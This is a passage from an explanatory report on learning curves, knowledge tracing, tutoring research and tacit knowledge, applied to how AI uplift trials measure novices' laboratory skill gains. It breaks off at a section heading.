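Y is the error rate or the time a task takes, X is the amount of practice, a is the difficulty of the skill, and b is the learning rate. When b is 0.5, four times as much practice halves the time. On an exponential curve with no lower limit, each halving of the time takes the same number of extra attempts. The table compares two people who both take 60 minutes on their first attempt and 30 on their fourth.

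| Attempt | Power law | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 4 | 30 | 30 |
| 7 | 23 | 15 |
| 10 | 19 | 7.5 |
| 16 | 15 | 1.9 |

Over the first four attempts, the two curves never differ by more than about five minutes, which ordinary variation between attempts could easily hide. By the sixteenth attempt, one person is eight times as fast as the other, although real tasks have a minimum time, which would narrow the gap. A trial with only a few attempts per person is therefore a poor basis for predicting how good people would become with months of practice.

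There is now good evidence against the power law for individuals. *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort argued in 2000 that exponential curves describe individuals better and that the power law appears when researchers average across people. In *Refining the Law of Practice* (2018), Evans, Brown and colleagues compared both curves with later refinements. A delayed exponential, in which people improve slowly at first before the exponential pattern sets in, fitted best for a clear majority of the kinds of task they examined. A novice who makes no progress over the first few attempts may therefore still be about to improve quickly.

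### Averages that describe nobody

Suppose two people both take 64 minutes on their first attempt. The fast learner halves the time with every further attempt, and the slow learner halves it every four attempts.

| Practice attempts completed | Fast learner | Slow learner | Average | Fall in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 minutes | 64 minutes | 64 minutes | – |
| 4 | 4 | 32 | 18 | 72% |
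| 8 | 0.25 | 16 | 8.1 | 55% |
| 12 | 0.02 | 8 | 4.0 | 51% |

Each person improves by a constant proportion every four attempts (94 per cent for one and 50 per cent for the other), so both follow an exponential curve. Their average improves by a smaller proportion each time, as it would under a power law, because the fast learner soon has almost nothing left to gain and nearly all further improvement comes from the slow learner.

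Liu, Siang and colleagues (2007) found this pattern when 16 adults practised a tracing task, some with a normal image and others with a reversed one. An exponential curve fitted the individuals best, while a power law fitted the group average best. The study was small, but mathematically the same thing could happen in any group whose members learn at different rates.

An average can also mislead if people stop practising at different times. Imagine 50 fast learners who succeed 40, 70 and then 90 per cent of the time over three attempts, then stop because they have mastered the skill. Another 50 people succeed 10, 20, 30 and then 40 per cent of the time over four attempts. The average rises from 25 to 45 to 60 per cent, then falls to 40 on the fourth attempt because only the slow learners are left, even though everyone improved with every attempt. Lee and colleagues cite a study of tutoring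 software in which Murray and colleagues looked at skills whose average curve seemed flat. After separating students into groups, they found evidence of learning in about 70 per cent of those skills.

Uplift trials have the same problem, because people normally stop attempting a task once they succeed. If AI helps the most able people succeed early, the AI arm's later attempts will come mostly from less able people, and its average curve could fall below the internet arm's even if AI helps everyone.

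### Knowledge tracing

Tutoring programs need to estimate from a few right and wrong answers whether a student has learned a skill. Many use Bayesian knowledge tracing, which treats a skill as something a person either has or lacks. It needs four probabilities: already having the skill (L), making a mistake despite having it (the slip rate, s), succeeding without it (the guess rate, g), and learning it at each attempt (the transition rate, t).

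After a correct answer, the program updates its estimate with Bayes' rule:

P(has skill | correct) = L(1 − s) / [L(1 − s) + (1 − L)g]

After a wrong answer, it uses:

P(has skill | wrong) = Ls / [Ls + (1 − L)(1 − g)]

It then allows for the chance that the person learned the skill during the attempt:

new L = P + (1 − P)t

Here P is the result of whichever update applied. With L at 0.30, s at 0.10, g at 0.20 and t at 0.20, a correct answer gives:

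P = (0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.27 / 0.41 = 0.66

new L = 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.20 = 0.73

A wrong answer would have lowered the estimate to 0.05, and the chance of learning during the attempt would then have raised it to 0.24.

In this model, too, the average learning curve doesn't match any individual's. Each person acquires the skill in one jump, but people jump at different times, so the average rises smoothly. With these numbers, the average success rate starts at 41 per cent and follows an exponential curve, closing a fifth of the remaining gap to 90 per cent with each attempt.

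Several situations can produce that same curve, so a group that knows more can look the same as a group that is better at succeeding without the skill. In the worked example, 30 per cent of people have the skill at the start and the rest succeed 20 per cent of the time. If nobody had the skill at the start but people without it succeeded 41 per cent of the time, the average success rate would be identical at every attempt.

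A novice who follows an AI system's instructions may succeed without having learned the skill. In this model, that is a higher guess rate. If AI raised the guess rate from 0.20 to 0.70, the estimated probability that the novice had learned the skill should be 0.48 after one correct answer. An analyst who kept the old guess rate would estimate 0.73, mistaking the AI's help for learning. Testing people afterwards without the AI would help distinguish the two.

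### Do some people learn faster than others?

The additive factors model treats learning as gradual:

logit p = ability + skill ease + rate × practice count

The chance of success, p, depends on how able the person is, how easy the skill is and how many times the person has practised it. In the basic version, the rate can differ between skills but not between people. An individual version allows both:

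logit p = (θ + θᵢ + βₖ) + (δ + δᵢ + γₖ) × T

T is the number of earlier attempts. The first bracket is the starting level, made up of a general average (θ), an adjustment for person i (θᵢ) and an adjustment for skill k (βₖ). The second bracket is the learning rate, made up in the same way.

In *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) used this model to ask why some students seem to learn faster than others. They analysed 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 students in 27 datasets from tutoring programs, online courses and educational games. The subjects included mathematics, science, languages and computing, and the students ranged from primary school to college.

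According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the typical student began at about 65 per cent accuracy and gained 0.09 in log odds per attempt. Each attempt therefore multiplies the odds of success by 1.09, so the first would raise accuracy to about 67 per cent. A typical student needed about seven attempts to reach 80 per cent. The next table shows how much that number changed for students who differed in only one respect.

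| Attempts needed to reach 80% accuracy | Student at the 25th percentile | Student at the 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Students differ in starting level | about 13 | about 4 |
| Students differ in learning rate | about 8 | about 7 |

Koedinger and colleagues found that students started at very different levels but improved at similar rates. They concluded that gaps in achievement come mainly from differences in opportunities to learn.

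Later studies have repeated the finding. *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”* (Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, 2024) found strong support for it among more than 15,000 users of a mathematics tutor. *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (2026) reports an average learning rate of 0.066 among 7,161 students who practised with AI, with half of them within about 0.005 of that. In college chemistry, *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* found that students' mathematics preparation was related to their initial knowledge but hardly at all to their learning rate.

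#### Objections to the finding

Justin Skycak, a critic of the study, makes two objections in *Critique of Paper*. The first is that the rates are less alike than the word "astonishing" implies. The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles was 0.018, a fifth of the typical rate of 0.09. If the two percentiles sat evenly around the typical rate, a student at the 75th would gain about 22 per cent more per attempt than one at the 25th, a modest difference that would add up over a long course of study.

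His second objection is that the model measures only learning from practice. Students usually receive some instruction first, and one who learns a lot from it will begin practice at a higher level. This appears in the model as a higher starting level, even though the student learned faster.

Lee and colleagues raise a more technical problem, which is that the estimated spread of learning rates depends on which attempts the model uses. They obtained 26 of the 27 datasets and reproduced the original result. Practice sequences varied greatly in length. In one online course, the 16 per cent with more than ten attempts supplied 80 per cent of the data. When they kept only the first ten attempts in each sequence, the estimated spread of learning rates rose in 18 of the 20 datasets they could analyse this way, by a median of 118 per cent, while the spread of starting levels barely changed.

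They also compared short sequences with long ones in nine datasets. In all nine, learning rates were higher on average and more spread out in the short sequences. In one college computing course, the average rate was 0.157 in sequences of up to ten attempts and 0.013 in longer ones. Part of this could be because learning curves flatten, so a straight line through early attempts is steeper than one through hundreds. Students who learn quickly also tend to stop sooner.

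Lee and colleagues regard the size of the differences in students' learning rates as an open question, and don't claim that the differences are large. Neither the original estimate nor theirs is clearly the right one. As a rough indication of scale, applying their typical changes to a typical dataset would raise the standard deviation of learning rates from about 28 to about 43 per cent of the average rate. Simpson and colleagues repeated the original analysis on new students, but this does not answer the objection, because the same model could give the same misleading estimate again.

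The finding that starting levels vary widely is therefore more certain than the finding that learning rates hardly vary. Neither would show that AI cannot speed up learning, because Koedinger and colleagues compared different students using the same software, whereas an uplift trial compares similar people using different tools. Even if everyone learned at the same rate from one tool, a better tool might raise that rate for all of them.

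The students also had unusually good conditions for learning, with clear questions and immediate feedback on each answer. A novice teaching themselves laboratory work often has neither, so AI may have more room to help.

### Four ways to get better results

AI could raise a novice's performance by giving them a higher starting chance of success, more improvement per attempt, more attempts per week or a higher ceiling. Suppose novices with only the internet start at a 10 per cent chance of success, close 15 per cent of the gap to a 70 per cent ceiling with each attempt, and make two attempts a week. The table shows the chance of success on the next attempt when one of these four factors changes and the others stay the same.

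| | On the first attempt | After four attempts | After two weeks | After eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet alone | 10% | 39% | 39% | 66% |
| Higher start (30% instead of 10%) | 30% | 49% | 49% | 67% |
| More gained per attempt (30% of the gap instead of 15%) | 10% | 56% | 56% | 70% |
| More attempts (four a week instead of two) | 10% | 39% | 54% | 70% |
| Higher ceiling (90% instead of 70%) | 10% | 48% | 48% | 84% |

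After two weeks, all four kinds of help have raised the success rate by 9 to 17 percentage points, and testing people only then would not show which kind was responsible. After eight weeks, three of the four have almost no effect, because everyone is close to the same ceiling. Whether a trial detects uplift can therefore depend on when people are tested.

The distinction also affects what a result implies for other tasks. A higher start may only mean that the AI gave a good plan for this task. More improvement per attempt would be more worrying if it carried over to new tasks, because people could then learn each new skill faster. More attempts per week help only if people have the money and materials for them. A higher ceiling would mean that people can reach a standard they would never have reached with the internet alone, however long they practised.

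### What a few attempts can show

The number of attempts per week is the easiest of the four to measure, because researchers can count them. A higher success rate on first attempts is also fairly easy to detect. If 10 per cent of first attempts succeeded in one arm and 30 per cent in the other, a trial would need about 60 people per arm to detect the difference with 80 per cent power.

The gain per attempt is harder to measure because it is the difference between two success rates and carries the error of both. A trial that compared each arm's improvement between the first and fifth attempts would need about 180 people per arm to detect the doubled rate in the table, and all of them would have to make a fifth attempt. The ceiling is even harder to measure, because a novice with only the internet would need about 16 attempts to come within five percentage points of it.

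In trials where people stop after their first success, needing fewer attempts is not enough to show faster learning, because people who are not learning at all also produce a run of failures followed by at most one success. In cell culture, Hong and colleagues observed a median of four attempts for internet users and three for AI users. Fixed chances of success of 20 and 25 per cent per attempt would give the same medians without any learning. In micropipetting, fixed chances of 9 and 14 per cent would give the observed medians of eight and five attempts.

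A rising success rate among the people still trying is a better sign of learning. The most able people tend to succeed first and leave, which lowers the rate, so it rises only if the others improve enough to outweigh that effect. A flat rate is harder to interpret, because learning could be offsetting the loss of able people.

Comparing learning rates between arms that made different numbers of attempts is also risky. In the internet-only example, people gain an average of 7.2 percentage points per attempt from the first attempt to the fifth, but 5.8 from the first to the eighth, because the curve flattens. If AI users made five attempts and internet users eight, AI users would seem to learn about 23 per cent faster even if both arms followed the same curve. Lee and colleagues warn about this kind of comparison in studies of tutoring. A fairer analysis would compare the arms over the same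 range of attempts, though the people who remain in each arm may still differ.

Estimating a separate learning rate for each person would not help much either. With little data per person, the individual additive factors model pulls each estimate towards the group average. Lee and colleagues found that in one dataset, with a median of seven attempts per student, this made students' estimated learning rates look far more alike than the model's own estimate of their spread implied. On the tasks where the arms clearly differed, the laboratory trial had about seven attempts per person or fewer, so its participants would seem to learn at similar rates even if they did not.

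More frequent attempts probably don't explain why AI users were faster in the laboratory trial. In micropipetting, the median number of attempts divided by the median number of days was roughly two and a half per day in both arms. Cell culture was similar, with AI users finishing about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. AI users could have had a higher start, gained more per attempt, or both. Participants could read and plan before their first attempt at either task, and anything they learned from AI during that time would count as a higher start.

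Scoring each attempt would show improvement that a record of passes and failures can hide. Hong and colleagues measured the percentage error of each micropipetting attempt and counted an error of more than 5 per cent as a failure. Someone whose errors fell from 40 to 20 to 8 per cent would have the same record of three failures as someone who stayed at 40 per cent.

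## What tutoring and expertise research says about speeding up skill

Education researchers have spent decades measuring how much good teaching can speed up a beginner's learning. Their best results come from programs with a set curriculum, known right answers and instant feedback. A novice working alone in a laboratory has none of these. The research therefore gives a rough idea of how much AI could help people learn under good conditions, and of which conditions matter.

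Most of these studies report an effect size in standard deviations:

effect size = (average score with tutoring − average score without) / standard deviation of scores

If untutored students average 60 points with a standard deviation of 15, an effect of 0.4 standard deviations adds six points. It would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 66th percentile.

### The two-sigma claim

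The most famous estimate, from Bloom's *The 2 Sigma Problem* (1984), is far larger. It draws on experiments by two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They compared ordinary classes of about 30 with one-to-one tutoring and with "mastery learning", in which a class takes regular tests and corrects its mistakes before moving on. After three weeks, the average tutored pupil scored two standard deviations ("two sigma") above the average pupil in an ordinary class, or at the 98th percentile of that class.

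Later researchers rarely found an effect close to this size. Paul von Hippel reread both dissertations for Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (2024) and concluded that the experiments were well designed but that tutoring was only part of the treatment. Tutored pupils who did badly on a quiz got corrections and a second quiz, while pupils in ordinary classes got neither. The mastery learning group also got corrections and second quizzes, but no tutors, and it beat the ordinary classes by about 1.1 standard deviations, which leaves about 0.9 standard deviations for the tutors.

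Even an effect of 0.9 standard deviations is high, because the tests were narrow. Anania and Burke taught probability and map-making, which the pupils had never studied, and tested only what they had taught. A 1982 review found that tutoring raised scores by 0.84 standard deviations on tests that researchers wrote for their own studies, but by only 0.27 on broad standardised tests. In a 2020 review of 96 randomised studies, the average effect was 0.37, and no study found an effect as large as two. The typical effect of an intensive, well-designed programme is about a third of a standard deviation on broad tests, according to Education Next.

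### From human tutors to programs

Estimates for tutoring software have also moved. Many researchers used to believe that students learn more the more closely a tutor follows their work, so that human tutors would do best and simple programs worst. VanLehn (2011), in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, argued that the benefit levels off once a program helps with each step of a problem. His review of the research that year found a median effect of 0.79 for human tutors across ten studies, or 0.68 without Anania's. VanLehn (2012) gave these averages for programs:

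| Type of program | Comparisons with no tutoring | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-based (responds to the final answer) | 165 | 0.31 |
| Step-based (responds to each step) | 28 | 0.76 |
| Substep-based (also discusses the reasoning within a step) | 26 | 0.40 |

Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, found almost no difference between the effects of step-based and substep-based programs (0.60 and 0.63) when every control group had conventional teaching. They excluded six reports in which the control group instead read text adapted from the tutoring program or watched recordings of other students' sessions. All six tested substep-based programs, and their median effect was 0.24. VanLehn's lower figure for substep-based programs, which is surprising because they give more detailed help, may therefore partly reflect tougher comparisons.

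Across the 50 evaluations that met their standards, Kulik and Fletcher found a median effect of 0.66, enough to take a student from the 50th to the 75th percentile. The type of test again mattered most, with average effects of 0.73 on tests designed for the course and 0.13 on standardised ones. Studies with up to 80 participants averaged 0.78, and those with more than 250 averaged 0.30. It is unclear how much of this gap is due to study size alone, because the large studies mostly tested a single algebra program, in schools, on standardised tests.

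### How a step-based tutor works

Suppose a student has to solve 3x + 5 = 20 and writes 3x = 25 next. A step-based tutor compares that line with the ones its rules allow and with common mistakes. It detects that the student added 5 to the right-hand side instead of subtracting it, and immediately marks the line wrong. If the student is stuck, it gives a general hint about doing the same thing to both sides, then a more specific one, and shows the correct line only if those hints fail. An answer-based program would give no feedback until the student entered a final answer, and would then only mark it wrong.

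The tutor also lowers its estimate of the student's skill at subtracting from both sides, using a method such as knowledge tracing, and picks another problem that needs the same skill. VanLehn calls the help within a problem the inner loop, and the feedback between problems and the choice of the next one the outer loop.

A general chatbot can perform most of these functions when a user asks, but it does few of them unprompted:

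| Function | Step-based tutor | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a mistake | Checks each step as the student enters it | Only if the user describes or shows the work |
| Help with it | Hints first, answer last | Usually gives the answer |
| Judge whether the student has learned the skill | Keeps a running estimate | Rarely |
| Choose the next problem | Yes | Leaves this to the user |

J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* similarly criticizes standard language models for often lacking context and giving direct answers instead of encouraging students to think.

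In a laboratory, the most serious gap is probably in noticing mistakes. A person who holds a pipette badly may not know to mention it, and many AI users in the laboratory trial never showed the models a picture. The models could correct these users' plans but could not see their technique.

Developers can add the missing functions. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a programming tutor in which a language model judges students' progress from their code and a separate algorithm uses those judgements to choose the next problem. In simulations, the judgements considerably improved the algorithm's performance. This works because a student's code shows nearly everything the student did, while a failed laboratory experiment leaves much less evidence of what the person did.

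### Trials of AI tutors

The best-known trial of a purpose-built AI tutor took place in a Harvard physics course. Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that the tutor outperformed "active learning", in which students work on problems together in class while a lecturer gives feedback. According to the broadcaster KQED, both groups worked through the same activities, and Kestin gave the tutor the feedback notes he had prepared for the class. He also instructed it to get students to attempt a problem before it revealed the answer.

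That result is impressive because active learning is a tougher comparison than an ordinary lecture. But an expert teacher had chosen the problems, worked out the answers and anticipated the mistakes, so the trial shows only what AI can do with good course material. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) points out that the students could also decide how long to study. The comparison therefore mixes study time with how much students learned per hour.

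Larger trials in schools have found smaller effects. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a randomised trial of 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, pupils in half of the classes spent about half of their lessons working in pairs with a tutoring version of Gemini. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations (interval 0.03 to 0.49). Google was testing its own product, but an outside organisation wrote and scored the tests without knowing which pupils had used it. Teachers planned the lessons and led a discussion after each session, so the effect can't be attributed to Gemini alone.

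In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested the AI tutor Khanmigo for two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils used it with practice software in their daily remedial mathematics sessions, and it coached them instead of giving answers. Their scores rose by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as the same software achieves without AI. Nearly every pupil tried the tutor, but it waited for them to ask for help, and the median pupil messaged it in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

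Contractor and Reyes ran the trial most like an uplift study. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar technical subject and write an essay on it. Half could use any AI tool, including an ordinary ChatGPT account, and half could use only traditional resources. Both groups spent about the same time, so any difference in test scores reflects how much they learned per hour. Students who had been allowed AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and 0.21 higher a week later.

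These gains are modest. The first is about seven percentage points on a five-question test, or roughly a third of a question. About 30 per cent of the AI group never used AI, so the effect on those who did was probably nearer 0.4. The test also measured knowledge of facts and concepts, and someone can understand a technique and still be bad at it.

The students without AI expected far more from it, guessing that it would have raised their later score by 25.5 points. The actual effect was 3.9 points. As in the laboratory trial, people's opinions of AI look like a poor guide to uplift.

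### Compressing years of experience

Ordinary tutoring has moderate effects, but a few military training programs show that much larger ones are possible. *Accelerating Development of Expertise* (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014) evaluated the Digital Tutor, which the US defence research agency DARPA built to train new Navy recruits to maintain computer systems. It compared 12 recruits who had spent 16 weeks with the tutor, 12 graduates of a 35-week classroom course, and 12 technicians with an average of 9.6 years' experience, whom the Navy had chosen because they were good at their jobs.

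The recruits with the Digital Tutor beat both other groups at finding and fixing faults. They outscored the experienced technicians by 4.2 standard deviations on that exercise and 3.1 on a written test. They also did less damage to the systems during the exercise.

Effects this large need careful interpretation. The groups worked in teams of three, so there were only four teams of each kind. If the members of a group perform similarly, the standard deviation is small, which makes the effect size very large. A commenter in the online discussion *DARPA Digital Tutor* worried that the designers had taught to the test. J. D. Fletcher co-wrote both this evaluation and the 2016 review, although the review treated the tutor's results as outliers and limited their influence on its averages.

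Still, recruits with four months' training outperformed technicians with nearly ten years on the job, which is hard to explain away. The exception was a computer security exercise, on which the recruits did no better than the technicians and possibly worse. The designers had modelled the rest of the tutor on people who were expert in both the subject and one-to-one teaching, but they had found nobody suitable for security, so they taught much of it by lecture. The gains seem to have depended on modelling the tutor on such experts.

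Fletcher and Morrison report that 20 to 25 hours of training on Sherlock, an earlier Air Force program, improved technicians' diagnosis of rare, difficult faults about as much as four years of work. Sherlock may have sped up learning this much because a simulator can present rare faults one after another, whereas a technician at work may wait months to see one. Tutoring can't shorten biological waiting times in the same way, such as the week a cell culture takes to grow.

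### Practice, feedback and the hands

Fletcher and Morrison attribute accelerated expertise to realistic "deliberate practice". The psychologist Anders Ericsson and his colleagues introduced the term in 1993 for practice designed, usually by a teacher, to improve a particular weakness through repeated attempts with feedback. Doing a job for many years is not deliberate practice, because people tend to repeat what they can already do.

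Psychologists disagree about how much deliberate practice explains differences in performance. *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) combined 88 studies and found that practice accounted for about a quarter of the differences between people in games and about a fifth in music and sports, but only around 5 per cent in education and 1 per cent or less in professions. Ericsson objected that many of those studies had counted activities, such as group practice, that did not meet his definition. He and Harwell reanalysed the data in 2019 with a stricter definition and found a share of 29 per cent, or 61 per cent after correcting for unreliable measurements.

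Both sides' figures measure how much of the difference between people practice explains, not how much practice improves a person. If every novice practised for 100 hours and improved enormously, practice would explain none of the differences between them, because they all did the same amount. The dispute matters more for predicting which novices will do well. If practice leaves much of the variation unexplained, a trial needs enough people in each arm to balance differences in ability, however carefully it controls their hours.

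Guidance can also stop helping as people improve, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. In *Levels of Expertise and Instructional Design* (1998), Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller taught apprentices to read electrical diagrams. Beginners learned more when the diagrams had explanations built in. After more training, the apprentices did better with the diagrams alone, apparently because it took effort to read explanations of things they already knew.

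A good tutor gives less help over time, but a chatbot will usually explain everything at the same length until the user tells it to stop. This could be one reason AI appeared to help novices more than technical participants in the RAND cyber trial, though that difference was well within the range of chance. A novice has to understand enough to ask a useful question, so the least able do not always gain most. In Sierra Leone, the effect was larger for pupils who began with better mathematics, at about 0.45 standard deviations for a pupil one standard deviation above average and 0.06 for one the same distance below. Google suspects that motivation, reading and unfamiliarity with computers held weaker pupils back.

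#### How slow feedback limits learning

Surgery gives some idea of how long hands-on skill can keep improving. Vickers and colleagues (2007), in *The Surgical Learning Curve for Prostate Cancer Control After Radical Prostatectomy*, studied more than 7,700 patients of 72 surgeons. The estimated chance of the cancer returning within five years was about 18 per cent for patients whose surgeon had done ten such operations before, and 11 per cent for those whose surgeon had done 250. Surgeons who go on to do hundreds of operations may have been better to begin with, so practice may not explain the whole gap. But these surgeons were already fully trained and had every written resource available. They also worked with slow feedback, since a surgeon may learn only years later that an operation failed.

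Faster feedback speeds up learning. In *Virtual Reality Training Improves Operating Room Performance* (2002), Seymour and colleagues randomly assigned 16 trainee surgeons to standard training alone or standard training plus practice on a simulator until they matched experts. When they later operated on real patients, those who had used the simulator removed the gallbladder from the liver 29 per cent faster and made about a sixth as many errors. The trial was small, but it shows that quick repetition outside the operating room can improve a hands-on skill.

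The speed of feedback can matter more than the quality of advice. The internet-only novice from the previous section starts with a 10 per cent chance of success, which rises with each attempt towards a ceiling of 70 per cent. If each attempt takes a week to give a result, the chance after eight weeks is 54 per cent. If each takes four weeks, the novice has time for only two attempts, and the chance is 27 per cent. Advice that doubled the amount learned per attempt would raise that to only 41 per cent. Running several attempts at once helps less than it seems to, because a mistake in technique will probably spoil all of them before the novice discovers it.

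AI could shorten the delay by suggesting an earlier check that would reveal a failure, or by helping to interpret a confusing result, but it cannot make a biological process run faster. We should therefore expect AI to speed up learning more in micropipetting, where a novice can measure an error within minutes, than in tasks that take days or weeks. The laboratory trial only partly fits this expectation, since its clearest gain was in cell culture.

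### Is tacit knowledge a barrier?

Some skills, such as riding a bicycle, are hard to learn from instructions because nobody has managed to write them down. This is called tacit knowledge, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi described by saying that we can know more than we can tell.

In *The TEA Set* (1974), a classic study, the sociologist Harry Collins followed scientists who were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. The design was public, but he found nobody who had built a working laser from published descriptions alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working one, though contact did not guarantee success. Part of the problem was that the original builders did not know which details mattered, so they could hardly have published them.

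In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applied this idea to weapons. She argued that state programmes with large budgets and trained scientists, including those of the Soviet Union and Iraq, achieved less than outsiders had feared. Specialised know-how belonged to particular people and teams and was hard to pass on in documents, and secrecy and poor management kept people from sharing it. On this view, a novice who gets information from a chatbot would still lack much of the know-how needed to build a weapon.

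Jia and colleagues, the SecureBio scientists who call the barrier a myth, reply that "tacit knowledge" covers too many things. They distinguish expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't, physical skill that comes only with practice, and knowledge spread across a team. They also estimate, from their own laboratory experience, how long various skills take to learn. Hong and colleagues' trial provides a partial check on these estimates, although its tasks match the skills only roughly.

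| Skill | Time to learn, according to Jia and colleagues | Novices in the eight-week laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without | About 80% mastered micropipetting, typically in two or three days |
| Carrying out a procedure and spotting common failures | Weeks to months | 55–69% succeeded at cell culture and 12–18% at virus production |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years | No separate test |
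| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years | No separate test |

The trial supports Jia and colleagues on manual techniques, because people with almost no experience and no teacher learned to use a micropipette faster than the estimate implies. Jia and colleagues also point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022. That is weaker evidence, because it shows only that people can learn these skills with teachers and supervised laboratories.

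The trial also gives some support to Ouagrham-Gormley. Few people finished all the core tasks, even with a stocked laboratory and none of the secrecy that hampered weapons programmes. But the low completion rate does not show that a lack of tacit knowledge was the cause. In their recoding, Rodriguez and colleagues traced most of the AI arm's cloning failures to a wrong plan, which is a problem of explicit information. Of those who failed with a workable plan, some probably lacked physical skill and others may have run out of time.

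Much of the remaining disagreement is about what a harmful project requires. Ouagrham-Gormley studied states that wanted reliable weapons in quantity, which takes adaptation, troubleshooting and teamwork. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier and takes years to acquire, but argue that the simplest route to misuse doesn't need it. Both could be right about the cases they consider. Uplift trials can't settle which case matters more, because they use harmless tasks that researchers have already divided into steps and supplied with equipment.

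AI will probably affect the three kinds of tacit knowledge differently. Models can supply judgement that experts have explained somewhere, perhaps in an obscure forum post, and this may replace part of the personal contact that Collins found essential. They are less likely to supply a detail that no expert has noticed. For physical skill, people may learn more by watching, which would explain why participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube highly. A model that could watch a novice work and comment on it would be closer to a human teacher than anything the participants used in 2025.

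### What carries over to uplift trials

Some features of an uplift trial favour large effects. Participants start with almost no skill, and the trial tests them on the same task they practised, as Anania and Burke did. The larger effects on narrow tests are therefore more relevant than the small ones on standardised exams.

The comparison with an internet arm is a reason to expect smaller gains from AI. Members of that arm have textbooks, videos and written procedures, so they are more like students who read text adapted from a tutoring program than like a group with no materials. Students who used tutoring programs outperformed such readers by only 0.24 standard deviations. AI users also have to set their own goals and notice their own mistakes, which a teacher would otherwise help them do. Very large effects such as the Digital Tutor's came from years of design work on one curriculum, and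 nobody has built such a course for the tasks in these trials.

The next table converts effect sizes into completion rates. The conversion assumes that skill follows a bell curve, that people finish if their skill is above a threshold, and that help raises everyone's skill by the same amount. The two starting rates come from the internet arm of the laboratory trial.

| Effect on skill (standard deviations) | Core tasks | Cell culture |
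|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6% finish | 55% finish |
| 0.24 (tutoring program compared with adapted text or recordings) | 10% | 64% |
| 0.33 (good human tutoring, broad tests) | 12% | 68% |
| 0.66 (tutoring program compared with ordinary teaching) | 20% | 78% |
| 2.0 (Bloom's claim) | 69% | 98% |

In the trial, 69 per cent of AI users succeeded at cell culture, an effect size of about 0.37. That would be ordinary for tutoring, although the data are also compatible with no effect. For the core tasks, an effect size of 0.33 would nearly double the completion rate, but the trial was too small to detect such a change reliably.

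By the same conversion, the gain the planners expected on the core tasks equals an effect of 0.64 standard deviations, almost exactly what purpose-built tutoring programs achieve over ordinary teaching. This was optimistic. Assuming an effect of 0.2 to 0.4 would have been closer to the evidence on general chatbots, but the trial would then have needed many more people or an easier task.

Tutoring studies usually take the tutor away before the test, so their effect sizes measure what people have learned. But novices in an uplift trial keep the AI until the end, and it can do some of the work for them, so their results could exceed every effect size in the table even if they learned nothing.

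## Learning a skill and being carried by the AI

A novice who completes a task with an AI system may have learned the task or only followed the AI's instructions. This difference may matter a great deal for judging danger or not at all, depending on whether the novice would still have the AI when they needed it.

Psychologists have long drawn a similar distinction between learning and performance. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as the relatively permanent changes that support long-term retention and transfer to new situations, and performance as what an observer can measure during practice or immediately afterwards. Either can change without the other. In a 1930 experiment by Tolman and Honzik, rats learned a maze without showing it in their performance. While they explored the maze without a reward, they made about as many errors as rats that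 never received one. When food appeared on day 11, their errors fell at once to about the level of rats that had been fed from the start.

Better performance during practice can also come with less learning. People who practise one thing over and over usually do better during the session, but people who spread their practice out usually remember more. Soderstrom and Bjork report that the practice conditions that produce the most errors often produce the most learning. An AI system that removes errors could therefore improve performance while reducing learning.

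For people using AI, the two quantities are assisted performance, which is what a person achieves while the AI is available, and unassisted skill, which is what the same person can do after losing access to it.

### Taking the AI away

Researchers separate the two with a withdrawal design. They test everyone without AI, let one arm practise with AI while the other practises without it, then remove the AI and test everyone again. This gives two effects:

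effect on assisted performance = AI arm's score during practice − other arm's score during practice

effect on unassisted skill = AI arm's gain from first test to last − other arm's gain from first test to last

Suppose both arms start at 30 per cent. During practice, the AI arm scores 80 per cent and the other arm 50. On the final test, taken without AI, the AI arm scores 45 per cent and the other arm 55. AI raised performance during practice by 30 percentage points but left unassisted skill 10 points lower than it would have been. The AI users still learned, but they gained 15 points while the other arm gained 25. Their score fell from 80 to 45 because they no longer had the AI, not because they lost skill.

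That mistake is easy to make when a study has no second arm. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of colonoscopies in which doctors working without AI found growths (adenomas) in 28.4 per cent of procedures before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The doctors may have lost skill, but *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that a before-and-after comparison cannot separate lost skill from changes in effort or in the mix of patients.

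Even a randomised withdrawal can mislead if the final test comes right after people lose access to the AI. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) notes that a drop in performance at that point may reflect motivation or adjustment to changed conditions rather than a lack of skill. Retesting people days later helps distinguish these explanations, but few trials have done so.

### Evidence that AI reduces learning

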